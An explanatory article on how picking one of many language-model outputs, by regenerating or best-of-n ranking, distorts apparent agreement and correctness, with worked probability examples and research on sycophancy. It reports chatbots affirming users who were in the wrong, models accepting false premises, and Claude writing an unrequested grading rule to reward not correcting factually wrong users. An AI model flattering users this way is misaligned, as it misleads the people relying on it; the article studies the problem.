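# Picking one of several AI outputs: how selection creates apparent agreement and apparent correctness

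## What changes when one of several outputs is picked

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently each time. A user who dislikes a reply can press "regenerate" to get another. A programmer can have a model write the same function ten times and keep a version that passes the tests. Software can also choose, by scoring many replies and passing on only the highest-scoring one. Each of these methods keeps one output and discards the rest, often before anyone else has seen them.

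Someone who sees only the selected output may conclude that the model agrees with a view it seldom endorses, or that it is right more often than it is. Picking an output doesn't change the model, but it can greatly distort how the model appears, and the size of the distortion follows from elementary probability.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text the user supplies), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains, the system then chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

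The system could always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that open-ended writing produced by maximizing probability is often bland and repetitive. Chatbots therefore usually sample, which means they draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a different draw near the start can change the whole answer. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Yes" will tend to continue with reasons for yes.

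A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides every score by the temperature, T, before applying softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to one. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.2 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, gives the example of asking for an unconventional cat's name. At temperature 0.2, all three replies are variants of "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington". At 0.7, the replies include "Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack".

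Many systems also exclude the least likely words. In top-p sampling, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) covers, the system keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities together reach a threshold, such as 0.9, and draws only from those.

At temperature zero the system always takes the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical outputs, but in practice they often do not. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced most of this variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds as it goes, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

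Users of many recent models cannot lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature except the default, and temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on older models. An error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction for a GPT-5 model.

### Drawing again and picking one

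Each output that a model generates for a given prompt is a *sample*, or draw. *Resampling* means generating more outputs for the same prompt. Asking "Are you sure?" is not resampling, because the prompt then also includes the model's first answer and the user's doubt.

The *selector* is whoever or whatever picks one output from several, such as the user, a paid rater or a piece of software. When nobody knows the true answer, software can pick among several attempts by taking the most common answer, having a second model check the work, or using a learned scoring function, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that when developers collect examples of better and worse outputs for training, the selector is most often a human annotator, a reward model or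 a model acting as judge.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the selector scores highest. In the standard definition, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) states formally, the draws are independent and the selector is a scoring function. A user who presses "regenerate" four times and keeps their favourite of the five replies has also carried out best-of-5, acting as the selector themselves.

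A *reward model* is trained to predict which output people would prefer. Its training data are people's rankings of two or more texts, the kind of human feedback that Anthropic describes in its glossary. Given a prompt and an output, the reward model returns a single number. Best-of-n uses this number only to rank outputs that already exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the language model needs no further training for this.

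A *verifier* is a check that accepts or rejects an output. Examples are a proof checker, a model acting as judge, and unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Verifiers vary considerably in strength. A proof checker goes through every step of a formal proof, while unit tests cover only the cases their author included. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*.

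### The chance that at least one output fits

Let p be the probability that a single output has some property. It might endorse the user's plan, or contain the right answer. A single output lacks the property with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, so that no draw affects another, these probabilities multiply, and all n outputs lack the property with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one output has it:

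P(at least one of n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.2, the chance that five draws all lack the property is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one has it is about 67%. With ten draws, the first figure falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the second rises to about 89%. A reply that the model gives one time in five will therefore usually appear if someone regenerates the output a few times.

| Chance per output (p) | 5 draws | 10 draws | 50 draws |
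|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rare outputs take more draws to find. If an output has probability p on each draw, roughly 3/p draws give a 95% chance of getting it at least once, which means 14 draws for p = 0.2 and 299 for p = 0.01. Few people would generate 299 outputs by hand, but a script can do it unattended.

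Someone who draws ten outputs and picks one at random gets an endorsement with probability 0.2, the same as with a single draw. The probability changes when the selector has a preference. A user who wants approval, and picks an endorsement whenever there is one, ends up with an endorsement 89% of the time. Stopping at the first endorsement, with a limit of ten draws, gives the same 89%. A user who wants criticism ends up with an endorsement only if all ten outputs endorse the plan, which happens about once in ten million tries. The two users will usually form opposite impressions of the model, even though they gave it the same prompt.

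If p is an average over questions with different success rates, the formula overstates the chance that several draws will include a right answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates differ from task to task, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40% of its outputs and another question never. Its average is 20%, so the formula gives an 89% chance of at least one right answer in ten draws. The true figure, averaged over the two questions, is about 50%, because ten draws will almost certainly include a right answer to the first question and cannot include one to the second.

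*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n samples is correct, whether or not anyone picks that sample. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish coverage from precision, their term for how often one can identify the correct samples. High coverage is of little use to somebody who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a 97% chance of success for ten draws that each have a 30% chance of being correct, assuming the selector always recognises a correct output.

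### What the model can say, what it usually says, and what is true

A picked output invites people to run three questions together: what the model can say, what it usually says, and what is true.

What a model *can* say is the easiest thing to establish, because one example is enough. A screenshot of a chatbot endorsing a view, for instance, proves that the endorsement was possible. We learn very little from this, because models can say so many things. Brown and colleagues observe that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero reaches perfect coverage. Real systems with a top-p cut-off do rule some sequences out, and nobody has an unlimited budget, but an enormous range of statements is still possible, including many that contradict one another.

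A single output can't show what a model *usually* says, because that depends on proportions across many outputs. For opinions, the relevant proportion is the *agreement rate*, the share of all samples for a prompt that endorse a given view. Estimating it requires counting the outputs that the selector would have thrown away. People who test AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) face the same distinction when they measure success, and Anthropic recommends two measures. One is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the other is the chance that all k succeed. With a success rate of 75% per attempt and three attempts, the first is 98% and the second is 42%. The first matters to a developer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, while the second matters to a customer who needs the agent to work every time. In *Pass@k is Mostly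 Bunk*, the engineer Marc Brooker (2026) objects to the popularity of the at-least-one figure as a measure of agents.

Even a complete count of the outputs does not establish which answer is true. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in 95 outputs out of 100, in which case the other five are the correct ones. An output's confident tone is not evidence that it is correct either. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes its work by saying it has booked a flight. The way to find out whether the booking exists is to check the reservation database.

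### Better drafts and mistaken impressions

Selection is still a reasonable practice. Someone who needs a headline can ask for ten and use the best, and discarding the other nine doesn't make the chosen one worse. OpenAI added this option to its coding tool Codex in June 2025. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes the company's announcement that users can have several responses to one task and pick the best approach. Each draw has a 0.1 probability of being in the top tenth of what the model produces, so by the formula, ten draws contain at least one such output with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the selector can recognise quality, the user gets a clearly better draft than a single request would usually give.

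This is legitimate because the user judges the draft on its merits and draws no conclusion from the fact that a model wrote it. The same is true of a formal proof found on the ten-thousandth attempt. If the proof checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly, the proof is as good as one found on the first attempt. But the 9,999 failures show how rarely the model succeeds, and anyone who reported that it "can prove such theorems" without mentioning them would be leaving out the more informative part.

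It is a mistake to treat the selected output as typical or as an independent opinion. The selector chose it for being unusual in some respect. If it was chosen for having the highest score, that score will also tend to overstate its quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The draws are statistically independent because none influences another, but an independent opinion is one the listener would have heard whichever way it went. A friend who gives advice once, and might have said no, offers an independent opinion. A chatbot's reply that reached the user only because it said yes mostly reflects the user's own preference, so it is weak evidence for the view it endorses.

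*Apparent agreement* is agreement in a picked output that is not supported by the agreement rate. Suppose an investor wants to put all her savings into one company's shares, and a chatbot endorses the plan in two outputs out of ten. She regenerates until she gets an endorsement, then shows it unedited to her husband as the AI's view. He doesn't know about the discarded replies, so he will naturally suppose that the chatbot favours the plan, even though eight outputs out of ten do not endorse it.

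Selection can also create *apparent correctness*, where an output passes a check or pleases a judge but may still be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that identifies leap years and tests each output on 2023, 2024 and 2025. Several fail, so the programmer keeps generating outputs until one passes. That function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it will get 2100 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

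## A user regenerates until the chatbot agrees

The investor's husband has seen the chatbot endorse his wife's plan once, and he doesn't know about the other replies. How much this endorsement should persuade him depends on how often the chatbot endorses good plans, how often it endorses bad ones, and how this reply came to be the one he saw.

### What one "yes" is worth

Suppose a user asks a model whether a claim is true, and the model answers yes or no. It answers "yes" 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If the user asks once and reports the answer, whatever it is, a "yes" is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the "yes" supports the claim. Someone who hears the "yes" multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If they started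 at even odds, they move to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%.

Now suppose the user is willing to ask up to five times and shows the listener a "yes" if one turns up. It looks the same to the listener as a "yes" from a single attempt, but it shows only that at least one answer in five was "yes". The probability of that is 1 − 0.3^5 = 0.998 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.20, so the "yes" is very weak evidence for the claim.

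Finally, suppose the user draws five answers, one "yes" and four noes, and shows them all. The "yes" could have come in any of five positions, so the probability of this result is 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 = 0.028 if the claim is true and 5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4 = 0.360 if it is false. The evidence now favours falsehood by 12.7 to 1. It is quicker to cancel the "yes" against one "no", which leaves three noes that each favour falsehood by 2.33 to 1, and 2.33 cubed is about 12.7.

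| What the listener learns | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single unselected "yes" | 0.700 | 0.300 | 2.33 to 1 for | 70% |
| At least one "yes" in five | 0.998 | 0.832 | 1.20 to 1 for | 55% |
| One "yes" and four noes | 0.028 | 0.360 | 12.7 to 1 against | 7% |

Hiding the four noes therefore makes fairly strong evidence against the claim look like moderate evidence for it. A listener who assumes the user asked only once would put the probability that the claim is true at 70%, when the five answers together warrant 7%. A warier listener, who suspects that the user was prepared to ask five times, would put it at 55%. That is right given what this listener knows, but it is still far above 7% because the listener doesn't know that the other four answers were noes.

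A "yes" is even weaker evidence if the user is willing to try more times. With ten tries, the likelihood ratio for "at least one yes" falls to 1.03, and with unlimited tries it falls to 1, which is no evidence at all. Five noes in a row would be much stronger evidence, counting 69 to 1 against the claim, but a user hoping for a "yes" has little reason to publish them.

Stopping at the first "yes" doesn't mislead a listener if the user reports how many tries it took. A "yes" on the first try is evidence of 2.33 to 1 for the claim. If the "yes" comes on the second try, the earlier "no" cancels it exactly. If it comes on the third, the evidence is 2.33 to 1 against the claim, and on the fifth it is 12.7 to 1 against. One "yes" and four noes in any other order would give the same ratio, so a listener who has the whole sequence doesn't need to know why the user stopped.

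The percentage of yeses depends on whether the answers are pooled or averaged by user. Suppose the claim is false and thousands of users each regenerate until their first "yes". Yeses will make up 30% of all their answers combined. But the average of the users' individual percentages will be about 52%, because everyone who gets a yes on the first try has a percentage of 100%.

### Five answers are not five witnesses

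The example overstates the evidence by treating the answers as independent, as though five people had each looked into the claim. All five come from one model with the same training, so they can all repeat the same misconception. Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from five samples will be off by at least 30 percentage points about a third of the time, while an estimate from 100 samples will usually be within nine points. The agreement rate is evidence about the claim only to the extent that the model is reliable on the subject.

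Suppose instead that the agreement rate for any claim is either 70% or 30%, and that the model leans towards the right answer on 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A hundred samples contain 70 yeses and 30 noes. They show only that the rate is 70%, which is four times as common among true claims as among false ones. The evidence therefore favours the claim by 4 to 1, and a million more samples would not raise that ratio. The simple calculation multiplies by 2.33 for each of the 40 surplus yeses and gives odds of about 500 trillion to 1.

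On the same assumptions, a single unselected "yes" favors the claim by 1.6 to 1, and one "yes" with four noes counts against it by 3.1 to 1 instead of 12.7 to 1. Hiding the noes still reverses the conclusion, but both the conclusion from all five answers and the misleading one from the "yes" alone are less certain than in the first calculation.

### Selecting without meaning to

People usually stop when a chatbot gives the reply they expected and try again when an unexpected reply looks like a glitch, though they rarely intend to manufacture agreement. Laura Smith, the deputy editor of *California* magazine, described writing a short story with AI Dungeon, a game that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Whenever she disliked a line or thought it was nonsense, she pressed the redo button, often several times in a row. This is ordinary editing in fiction, and Smith told her readers about it. On a factual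 question, the same habit means that users stop looking for evidence when they get an answer they like, which statisticians call optional stopping.

Regenerating gives the user more draws, and rewording the question can also raise the chance of an endorsement on each draw. If the chatbot endorses the user's view 20% of the time when asked a neutral question and 50% of the time when asked a leading one, switching to the leading question raises the chance of at least one endorsement in five draws from 67% to 97%.

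The change of wording can be slight, and the user may well think of it as clarifying the question, which it sometimes is. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) compares the neutral question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which falsely assumes that eating them is harmful. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that models tend to go along with such premises because they generate text that fits the prompt, and that each agreeing reply then becomes part of the context for the next one. This would add to any tendency to agree that models acquire from the people who rate their answers. Du offers no new data and notes that researchers have not measured the effect extensively.

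Uneven checking is harder to notice, because each check is a good idea. Suppose a user who believes a claim accepts any "yes" but responds to a "no" by asking once more and accepting the second answer. With the original rates, the chance of ending up with a "yes" to a false claim rises from 30% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. Or suppose the user looks up every "no" in a reliable reference work but never looks up a "yes". This corrects every mistaken "no", so the user ends up better informed than someone who checks nothing. But each mistaken "yes" goes uncorrected, so every remaining error favours what the user already believed.

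Sharing screenshots can have the same effect even if nobody asks twice. If a thousand people each ask a chatbot a question once, and it gives a startling reply 1% of the time, about ten will see that reply. Those ten are the most likely to post their results. Their followers then see several people who don't know one another reporting the same behaviour, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is common. This can hurt a model's reputation as easily as help it, since people also share blunders.

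### How much the answers vary

How much choice a user gains by regenerating depends on how much the chatbot's answers vary. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked a free version of ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business research papers were true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times, first in 2024 and then with a newer model in 2025. Particle News' *WSU-led study finds ChatGPT inconsistent on scientific true-or-false with only modest gains* reports that the answers were consistent only about 73% of the time, and that some hypotheses got five "true" and five "false" answers.

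Particle News also reports that ChatGPT correctly flagged only about 16.4% of the false hypotheses. If it accepted the other 83.6%, an answer of "true" would multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by at most 1/0.836, or about 1.20, even if ChatGPT also accepted every true hypothesis. That is no stronger as evidence than the selected "yes" in the worked example, even though nobody selected these answers.

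Those tests repeated a fixed wording. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of rewording from the variation that occurs anyway. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with each of 200 English statements expressing stereotypes. They put the question in five wordings with the same meaning, made the models choose between two answers, and set the temperature to zero. The answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 274 of the 1,600 pairs of a model and a statement, or 17.1%.

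Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. To measure this, the researchers made three identical calls for each of 320 pairs, and the answer changed in 20 of them, or 6.3%. To match the three calls, they then compared every set of three wordings from the five, and on average the answer changed in 10.5% of pairs. Rewording therefore added about four percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly one to seven and a half. More than half of the changes across three wordings could have come from repetition alone.

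These results suggest that regenerating until the chatbot agrees will fail on most questions and succeed on a minority where the model is nearly undecided. About 83% of the pairs got the same answer under all five wordings. The setting probably understates the problem, because chatbots normally run at temperatures above zero, where answers to the same prompt vary more.

Wording also affects people trying to measure a model's views honestly. The share of stereotypes that a model endorsed moved by 5 percentage points between wordings for the steadiest model and by 14 for the least steady. Gan and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting 200 responses per model, either using a single prompt template or spreading the responses randomly over 360 templates that varied the task, the assigned role and the tone. The single-template results differed from the average over all 360 templates by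 10.6 points on average, and the random-template results differed by 1.9. Repeating one wording many times gives a precise estimate for that wording, but that estimate may be a poor guide to how the model answers in general.

Cropping a screenshot can also remove information. In a separate test, the same researchers required models to make a choice and then explain it. In 31.2% of nearly 8,000 responses, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. Some tasks forced the model to pick an option, so the choice was not necessarily an opinion, but someone who saw only the choice could easily take it for one.

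### Do people regenerate for agreement?

No published study appears to have measured how often people regenerate until a chatbot agrees with them, or how far this misleads them or others. Chat logs such as WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, are an obvious place to look, but logs usually do not show what the user believed beforehand or which reply they later quoted, even if every discarded reply is preserved.

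*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of logs from a tool that edits code on request for programmers at Google. Of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous prompt word for word, within ten minutes and at the same place in the code. In rare cases a programmer sent the identical prompt up to 13 times. After rejecting an edit, programmers' two most common next steps were to start typing for themselves (33.5%) and to send the tool another request (24.3%). The figures show that resampling is a normal habit, but these users wanted working code, so they don't show that anyone resamples to find agreement.

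*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) quotes chat users who asked again without saying what was wrong with the previous answer. One repeated a request for wallpaper prompts and added only the word "Best", and another, who had already received 20 ideas for summer-camp themes, asked for 20 more.

An experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question of belief more directly. The researchers gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them consult GPT-3.5 through an interface with a button for regenerating replies. They wanted to know how far people would defer to the model, and they arranged the questions so that the model's answer, recorded beforehand, was right on three out of four.

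On average, participants gave that answer a probability of 53% before the conversation and 81% afterwards, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. An answer from a model that is right three times in four justifies a likelihood ratio of 3, so participants gave the model slightly more weight than its record justified, although they had a whole conversation to go on and not just one reply. If people give similar weight to a reply that somebody has picked out for them, the error will be far larger.

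Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's recorded answer than the other participants did, with a ratio of about 2.9 compared with 5.0. They were also more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

Variation between answers sometimes helped. Recchia and colleagues reviewed 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer even though the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time, presumably because the participant had phrased the question differently or by chance in the sampling. A second answer is useful to someone who will take it seriously whether or not it agrees with them.

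Some evidence also suggests that people don't simply look for agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which of three AI advisers to ask about a dilemma. They chose the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Participants therefore chose an adviser that agreed with their decision 60% of the time, while random choice among the three would have given 67%. Still, choosing whom to consult is different from choosing which reply to keep. A person may sincerely want a different perspective and still press "regenerate" after reading it.

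### A disputed photograph and a robot's essay

In September 2025 Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check claims they find online, published an example involving AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025) summarises the example: AI Mode usually dealt correctly with a common piece of misinformation but occasionally repeated it. The claim concerned a photograph said to show Shirley Slade, an American pilot of the Second World War. The wrong answers accurately summarised web pages that were themselves mistaken. Two people who each asked once could have posted opposite screenshots, both genuine, and someone who wanted the claim to be true could have kept asking until AI Mode confirmed it.

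Caulfield advises asking a follow-up question, such as what the evidence is for and against the photograph being real. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he reports more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, in which almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. The answers were scored by an automatic grader he built.

Users move on from the first answer both when they regenerate and when they follow Caulfield's advice, but Caulfield asks his follow-up question whatever the first answer was. In one demonstration he didn't read that answer, so his opinion of it could not have influenced what came next. His question also asks for both sides in a single reply. A user who follows the advice only when the first answer is disappointing is back to uneven checking.

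The best-known early public case of selection concerned apparent skill more than apparent agreement. In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an essay by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, generated eight articles, and the opinion editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she considered most thought-provoking (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*). Readers shared the result more than 46,000 times.

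The essay argued that people have nothing to fear from AI, but the prompt had asked for that argument and supplied an opening that included the words "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." The essay's position therefore didn't indicate what GPT-3 usually produced on the subject. The selection instead changed how well GPT-3 appeared to write.

Splicing passages from several drafts can improve an essay far more than picking one whole draft. Suppose an essay needs six good passages, and each passage the model writes has a one-in-five chance of being good, independently of the rest. The chance that all six are good is about one in 15,600 for a single draft, and about one in 2,000 for at least one of eight drafts. But an editor who can take the best version of each passage from the eight drafts will get six good ones about a third of the time. Real passages don't fit together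 this neatly, so the figures exaggerate the gain, but a spliced essay can easily be better than anything the model would write in one go.

On the day of publication, The Next Web (2020) objected that the *Guardian* had not shown its edits or published the original outputs in full, which made it hard to tell how much of the essay's quality came from the editors. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that the piece was reasonable journalism, but that he would have liked to see the raw material. He also said the newspaper had mentioned the human contribution only at the end.

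Fontanella-Khan replied that editors do the same with human writers. She said that publishing one draft would have lost the variety of the others, and publishing all eight would have been too much. She thought the essay representative of "the best outputs of GPT-3", which is a fair description, but the best outputs differ from the usual ones. The comparison with human writers is also weaker than it looks, because people don't read an edited column to find out whether humans can write. Many readers did take this essay as a test of whether a machine could, and they needed the eight drafts as well to judge that.

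## Human raters choose between answers

Users who regenerate a reply are choosing between answers for themselves. AI developers also have people choose between answers, on a much larger scale, to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any taste that raters share can therefore influence the answers everyone gets.

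A single choice doesn't show why the rater made it. Suppose a user writes that they were right to skip a friend's wedding, and the rater prefers the answer that agrees. The rater may think the user was right, may find agreement pleasant, or may have picked the better-written answer without caring which side it took. To find out which reason is common, researchers have to compare many choices and know whether the users were right.

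### An early sign that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for patterns in hh-rlhf, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices between AI answers that Anthropic had collected. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had expressed. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight w and predicts the rater's choice from the weighted sum of the feature values x:

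P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

If two answers are equal on every feature, S is zero and the rater has a 50% chance of choosing each. A feature with a weight of 0.24 raises this to 56% for the answer that has more of it, which is about the largest effect any single feature had. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from the fitting. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

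Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some reruns of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

This regression adds features up and gives matching a single weight, which averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. It therefore cannot represent a rater who rewards agreement when the user is right and punishes it when the user is wrong. The feature also includes answers that aren't flattery. If a user asks for recipes without meat, an answer that supplies them matches the user's preferences better than one that suggests chicken.

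### Was the agreement warranted?

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two kinds of agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts agreement as sycophantic only if the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Their grader is a language model that works in two steps. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify. It then places the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The position on the scale measures how agreeable the answer is, and the label determines whether agreement was appropriate. In one of the researchers' reference cases, a tenant whose daughter fell ill after the landlord ignored black mould plans to open several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings.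 An answer can sympathise with the tenant's anger, but it agrees inappropriately if it also endorses the fake reviews. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website enter their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, crowdworkers took the role of the user and picked the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, a project to study diverse values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim, and split each four-way choice into pairs. Their main measure, a margin, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable, minus the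 share in which it was the less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. When ties are included, HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties.

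In the original four-way choices of Community Alignment, the chosen answer was uniquely the most agreeable only 5.3% of the time, so a preference for the most agreeable answer can explain very few of the annotators' choices. Picking at random would give 25% if one answer were always the most agreeable, but ties often left no single most agreeable answer, so the low figure doesn't show that annotators avoided agreement.

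The margins vary a great deal with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement most when it was warranted or at least defensible, and only slightly when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena voters showed the opposite pattern, favouring agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table. Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured agreement with such claims, with a margin of −2.3 points.

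These figures support a narrower version of the earlier account. The margin is modest overall, close to zero in one dataset, and often largest where an honest adviser would agree with the user too. If raters simply liked answers that agreed with them or with users, the margin should be large everywhere, including where the user was wrong. Part of the effect in the 2023 regression probably came from raters rewarding answers that agreed with users who were right.

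A weaker version of the account still holds, though, because raters did little to discourage unwarranted agreement. The researchers also recorded whether or not each answer agreed inappropriately. Their percentages imply that when exactly one answer in a pair did, raters chose it 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. If raters had minded the error, they would have chosen those answers much less than half the time.

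Raters were less likely to choose an answer that made the opposite error, strongly challenging a valid claim. When only one answer in a pair did this, they chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. The answers in a pair also differ in other ways, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of either error. But training on such choices would penalize a model more for wrongly contradicting a user than for wrongly agreeing.

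Even good choices by raters could teach a reward model to favor agreement too broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid, and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. They did not train models on the three datasets, so they don't know how far this happens. How strongly such a preference shows up in a chatbot's answers also depends on how many candidates the reward model chooses from.

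The broad result doesn't depend on the choice of grader. Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also produced positive margins in all three datasets, and the margin was again smallest in Community Alignment. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random errors of this kind would tend to shrink the margins, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger. Such errors also make the figures for particular kinds of claim less certain than the totals.

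Raters' tastes may explain only part of chatbots' tendency to agree, and the same researchers tested two other possible causes. One was the written instructions given to AI judges, which some developers use instead of human raters. The researchers picked 20 values that sound good but seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading guide for each. In the guide for social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for that. A small Llama model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values.

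The other cause was personal information. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the profiles were synthetic and the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit agreement. Still, the profile changed the answers of models that had already been trained, with no rater involved.

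### Users trust advice that takes their side

Personal conflicts are a harder test than the mixed topics in these datasets, because a user who has behaved badly may not want to hear it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

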